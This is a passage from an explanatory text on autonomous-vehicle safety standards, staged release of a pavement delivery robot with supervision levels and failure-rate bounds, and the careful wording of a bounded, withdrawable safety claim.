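Several standards for road vehicles already cover parts of this evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, list the main ones:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in hardware and software |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough |
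| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles |
| ISO 34502 | Tests based on driving scenarios |
| UL 4600 | Assessing the overall safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe |

Liu and colleagues argue that these standards concentrate on faults in the vehicle's own systems, such as failed sensors and perception errors, and pay too little attention to how the vehicle behaves among other road users. A car can detect everything correctly and still cause a crash by braking hard in front of somebody. They also consider tests on predetermined scenarios insufficient and want an unbiased estimate of the crash rate. They believe that no systematic programme of independent tests for self-driving cars exists yet and that companies have published little about their own procedures.

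An outside organization could carry out two proposed tests without knowing how the car works. One resembles a human driving test and checks basic skills, such as following another car or reacting when one cuts in, at several levels of risk. The other estimates the crash rate in simulated traffic by importance sampling, much as the 2023 study did.

The driving test is there partly because crashes also happen in ordinary situations. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A company can therefore handle corner cases well and still have most of its crashes left to prevent. This does not mean that ordinary situations are riskier per mile, since most driving is ordinary.

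Developers of a pavement robot could use the same structure, even though the robot is not a car. A safety case in the style of UL 4600 would have a place for each part of the combined bound, and an outside reviewer could check the reconstructions and paired trials separately. Conforming to a standard would not by itself support claim C, which needs a measured failure rate.

### Releasing the robot in stages

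Before its release, the robot in the example has a bound of about 3 percent, which is enough for a supervised trial but far from enough for driving alone. The company can collect the missing evidence by increasing the number of deliveries and reducing supervision step by step:

| Stage | Supervision | Deliveries without failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attendant walks beside each robot | 300 | 1% |
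| 2 | A remote driver watches each robot | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | One remote driver watches ten robots | 30,000 | 0.01% |

Supervision prevents some of the robot's failures. Kalra and Paddock describe how car developers analyse each intervention afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. That analysis may itself rely on a simulator, so it is safer to count every takeover for safety reasons as a failure. An attendant also changes how pedestrians behave, which is a good reason to leave the first 300 deliveries out of the final count.

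The company must also learn about its robots' failures. A robot may brush against somebody and drive on without logging an incident. Even car crashes often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated total of 382. If the company hears about only half of its robots' failures, the true rate is twice the recorded one. It should therefore have people check a random sample of recordings and make it easy for residents to report incidents.

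The conditions for withdrawing the claim have to be fixed before the first delivery, when nobody knows which results they would have to explain away. Reasonable conditions include:

- **Too many failures.** At a rate of one in 10,000, the company can expect two failures in 20,000 deliveries, and six or more would occur only 1.7 percent of the time. Six failures are therefore a good reason to withdraw. This check is slow, though. If the true rate were three in 10,000, it would have only a 55 percent chance of detecting the problem within 20,000 deliveries.
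- **A serious injury.** The company should stop the robots and investigate after a single case, without waiting for statistical evidence.
- **A new version.** Retraining the network or changing a sensor produces a different robot, and the old count does not apply to it. A company that updates its software every week will never reach 30,000 deliveries with one version unless its fleet is very large.
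- **New conditions.** The claim lapses when the town changes in a way that the evidence does not cover.

Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers use, and recommend regulations that can change as evidence accumulates. A single company can apply the same idea by giving its claim an expiry date.

### Two ways to word the claim

Here is a badly worded claim:

> We trained our robot against an adversary that seeks out its weaknesses, so it is provably robust to real-world corner cases. It completed 10,000 simulated deliveries without a failure.

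The theorem behind "provably" concerns regret on simulated levels, and it applies only at an equilibrium that nobody has shown the training reached. The claim omits what counts as a failure, which town it applies to and which version of the robot it covers. The 10,000 deliveries put a bound only on the simulated failure rate, and readers cannot tell how often the streets in that test occur in reality.

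Now suppose the company has finished its staged release, with two failures in 70,000 deliveries. By the same calculation as before, the 95 percent upper limit is 0.9 failures per 10,000 deliveries. It could then write:

> Between 1 March and 9 May 2027, version 4.2 of our robot made 70,000 deliveries in the town centre, in daylight and at temperatures above 3 °C. Two of them failed. A failure is any contact with a person, unplanned entry into the road, takeover by a remote driver for safety reasons, or parcel that does not arrive. If future deliveries are like these and independent of one another, we are 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 will fail. This claim does not cover ice, snow, darkness or other towns, and we have made too few deliveries to state a rate for serious injuries. We trained the robot on simulated streets with high estimated regret. On twenty test streets,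 it completed more deliveries than one trained on random streets for the same computing time. We have not established a limit on its regret, and the failure rate above does not depend on simulation. We will withdraw this claim if six of the next 20,000 deliveries fail, if a robot seriously injures anyone, or if we change the driving software or sensors. Otherwise it expires on 30 September 2027.
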